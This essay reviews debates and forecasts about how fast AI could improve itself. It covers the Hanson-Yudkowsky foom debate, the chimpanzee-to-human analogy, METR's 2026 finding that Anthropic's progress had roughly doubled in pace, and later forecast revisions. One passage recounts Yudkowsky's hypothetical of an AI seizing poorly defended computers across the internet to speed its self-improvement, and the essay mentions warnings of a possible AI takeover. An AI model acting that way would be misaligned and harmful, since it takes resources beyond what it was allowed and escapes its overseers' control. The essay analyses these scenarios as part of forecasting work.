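*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether the improvement would be concentrated in one system or spread across the economy.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

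The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could support such a loop. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

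IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives the general form of this view. Things improve as people use them, and a system with many interacting parts improves more smoothly than any one part. The world economy has the most parts, so it should improve most smoothly.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factors were how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its next improvement, and how much each success helped with the next. He argued in *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that when AI closes this loop, progress should either die out or explode. He predicted that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole," because a takeoff at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

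Readers raised good objections in the comments. Yudkowsky had illustrated the loop with compound interest, which can double an investment in a day or a century, so the equation alone doesn't favor a fast takeoff or a slow one. One reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gradual takeoff if, as he said, nobody could calculate its course. The reader added that people would do all the early work on an AI, so progress would start at a human pace.

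A takeoff lasting between a month and 30 years is more likely than it sounds. If takeoff could last anywhere from a minute to 10,000 years, and every tenfold range of durations is equally likely, the chance is about one in four.

Yudkowsky expected sudden gains in hardware to help an AI get through periods of slow improvement. In one example, an AI would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, so it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, which would cut the time to five years. Leading developers already run their models on a large share of the world's AI chips, so nobody has a 10,000-fold reserve of suitable hardware.

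Another reader came close to describing today's systems, writing that the code of a working AI would probably be fairly short and already well optimized, and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that are hard to reorganize.

Events since 2008 have favored each side on different points. Progress has come from many small improvements, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which fits Hanson's view. But AI became broadly capable much sooner than a process lasting many decades would suggest. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning also scaled and generalized faster than the position he defended against Hanson implied. Several companies could go through a takeoff together within a year, in which case Hanson would be right about concentration but wrong about speed.

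### From chimpanzees to humans

The human and chimpanzee lineages split only a few million years ago. Yudkowsky notes that the two species share 95 percent of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy. Yet only humans developed science and industry. A small final change may therefore have carried human ancestors over a threshold beyond which their abilities grew enormously, and AI might cross a similar threshold with little warning.

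Yudkowsky wrote that the history only "lightly suggests" this. Over a few million years, the effects of many adaptations could have added up, and AI that people design may not develop the way brains evolved.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for what made humans powerful. Chimpanzees can't do laboratory work because they were never selected for it, not because selection for it failed. Humans have a much smaller lead at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve for. Evolution also can't favor a trait for its future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to later generations. Once selection did begin to favor general intelligence, progress may have been fairly steady.

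AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful. Christiano therefore expects an AI somewhat below human level to have much of a human's economic value, so AI would have large effects on the world before superintelligence arrived.

Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thought that such changes almost certainly existed, since humans evolved. The commenter argued that the important question for AI is whether developers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes. If developers keep looking, they should find most such changes early, while the systems are still weak and the effects small.

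Language models have so far developed more as Christiano expected. Companies made money from them long before they could do a day's work unaided, and the length of the tasks they could complete grew over several years without one enormous leap. But they still lack continual learning. The chimpanzee argument concerns a similar ability, because humans became powerful by accumulating skills and passing them on. Developers have looked for a way to add continual learning for years. If one discovery supplied it, the models' abilities could still rise abruptly.

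A gradual takeoff can also start soon and move quickly. In a section of his 2018 essay called "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argues that the world changes earlier if useful AI arrives before superintelligence. Yudkowsky discusses this section in a later exchange with Christiano. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano warned in November 2026 of very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

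### Forecasts after METR's assessment

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace changed several forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this by November at less than 4 percent. They now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In their view, broad superhuman competence could well follow automated research within a year.

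They used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' reported speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
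| Use the full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because these methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and Anthropic's reports about itself. The full model gives a later date if its runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model itself may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion.

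Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent but, without a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Davidson takes METR's report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He says the acceleration "could still go either way", partly because the doubling happened while training compute continued to grow.

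A pilot study gives a rough idea of what forecasters thought a year before these events. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters about a threefold acceleration, defined as some two-year period before 2029 containing as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines additional computing power with better algorithms.

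The experts' median probability was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave 20.5 percent and the superforecasters gave 18 percent. So most of this difference was about whether AI would reach that level. The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, a median chance above 18 percent, and the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 percent. This gap did not close even when the groups supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

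With so few participants, the percentages are only suggestive. But the question can soon be tested, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of January 2027. If the pace were twice the old rate at that point and rose steadily, it would have to reach four times the old rate by the end of 2028 to average three times the old rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic uses a different baseline and a different measure, so it isn't enough to settle the question by itself.

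### What the loop loses

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. Runaway improvement would require models to keep improving themselves, each round to bring larger gains than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will prevent all three, and that progress will look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential.

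Small losses compound quickly in a self-improvement loop. Suppose a gain passes through three steps, from a better model to better ideas, then to successful experiments, and then to the next model. If each step preserves 80 percent of the gain, each round's gain is about 51 percent as large as the previous round's. All the later rounds together add about as much as the first.

Lambert's first reason is that AI can automate only narrow parts of research. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error in predicting text, but the best researchers must make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at other tasks. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, researchers had high hopes for software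 that would design models automatically, but it never changed how he worked.

Additional agents also help less and less. Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, but that few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. People also decide which projects get computing power, and they are unlikely to give AI systems working alone billions of dollars' worth of it. Lambert thinks this will slow progress only slightly.

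Models still do poorly when choosing what to measure or which findings matter, which supports the point about narrow research. The point about managing agents is weaker, because one agent coordinated 999 others in Anthropic's experiment with the Fermat proof, although that work was unusually easy to divide and check. METR's later finding that the pace had doubled is also hard to reconcile with linear progress, unless it turns out to be a one-time jump. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, and he thinks AI could replace most remote workers without a fast takeoff. He therefore disagrees with Lifland and colleagues mainly about what happens after that.

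### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found that measurable progress was going at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which would put takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, preliminary data suggested a pace of 75 percent.

The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores and data center construction. AI's speedup of research, the measure most relevant to takeoff, had reached only 17 percent of the prediction. Yet by November, AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario, according to METR's estimate. Either the speedup grew very suddenly or at least one of these measurements was poor. AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80 percent of the prediction, also overtook it.

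The forecasters' dates have moved back and forth. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt "somewhat more confident". The large revision came less than three months later. It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but swings this large mean any single date could easily be wrong by years.

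Revisions can also go too far. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. In November, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast now looks fairly good.

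### Ten years of progress in one

AI could improve very fast whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. If progress held steady at ten times its previous pace, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

For comparison, if the progress made from the start of 2017 to the end of 2026 were packed into one calendar year, AlphaZero would appear in early February, GPT-4 in mid-August, and Claude Opus 4.6 in late November. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026, would come in the last week of December.

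Making AI progress ten times as fast is much harder than making researchers ten times as fast, which Cotra associates with only a doubling of the pace of progress. If software accounts for half of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software would have to improve 19 times as fast. If labor and experiment compute are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, researchers would have to work about 360 times as fast. If the elasticity were 0.71, no amount of labor could make overall progress much more than three times as fast without more compute for experiments.

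Ten years of progress would still take only five years at twice the old pace, and three years and four months at three times. Accelerating progress can be slower at first than progress at a constant tenfold pace. If the pace starts at twice the old rate and doubles every six months, the first ten years of progress take about 18 months instead of 12, but the next ten take only about five and a half months.

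Institutions that work at a human pace would have trouble with either. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted from August 12 to October 29, 2026. At ten times the old pace, the models would have made progress in that time that used to take more than two years.
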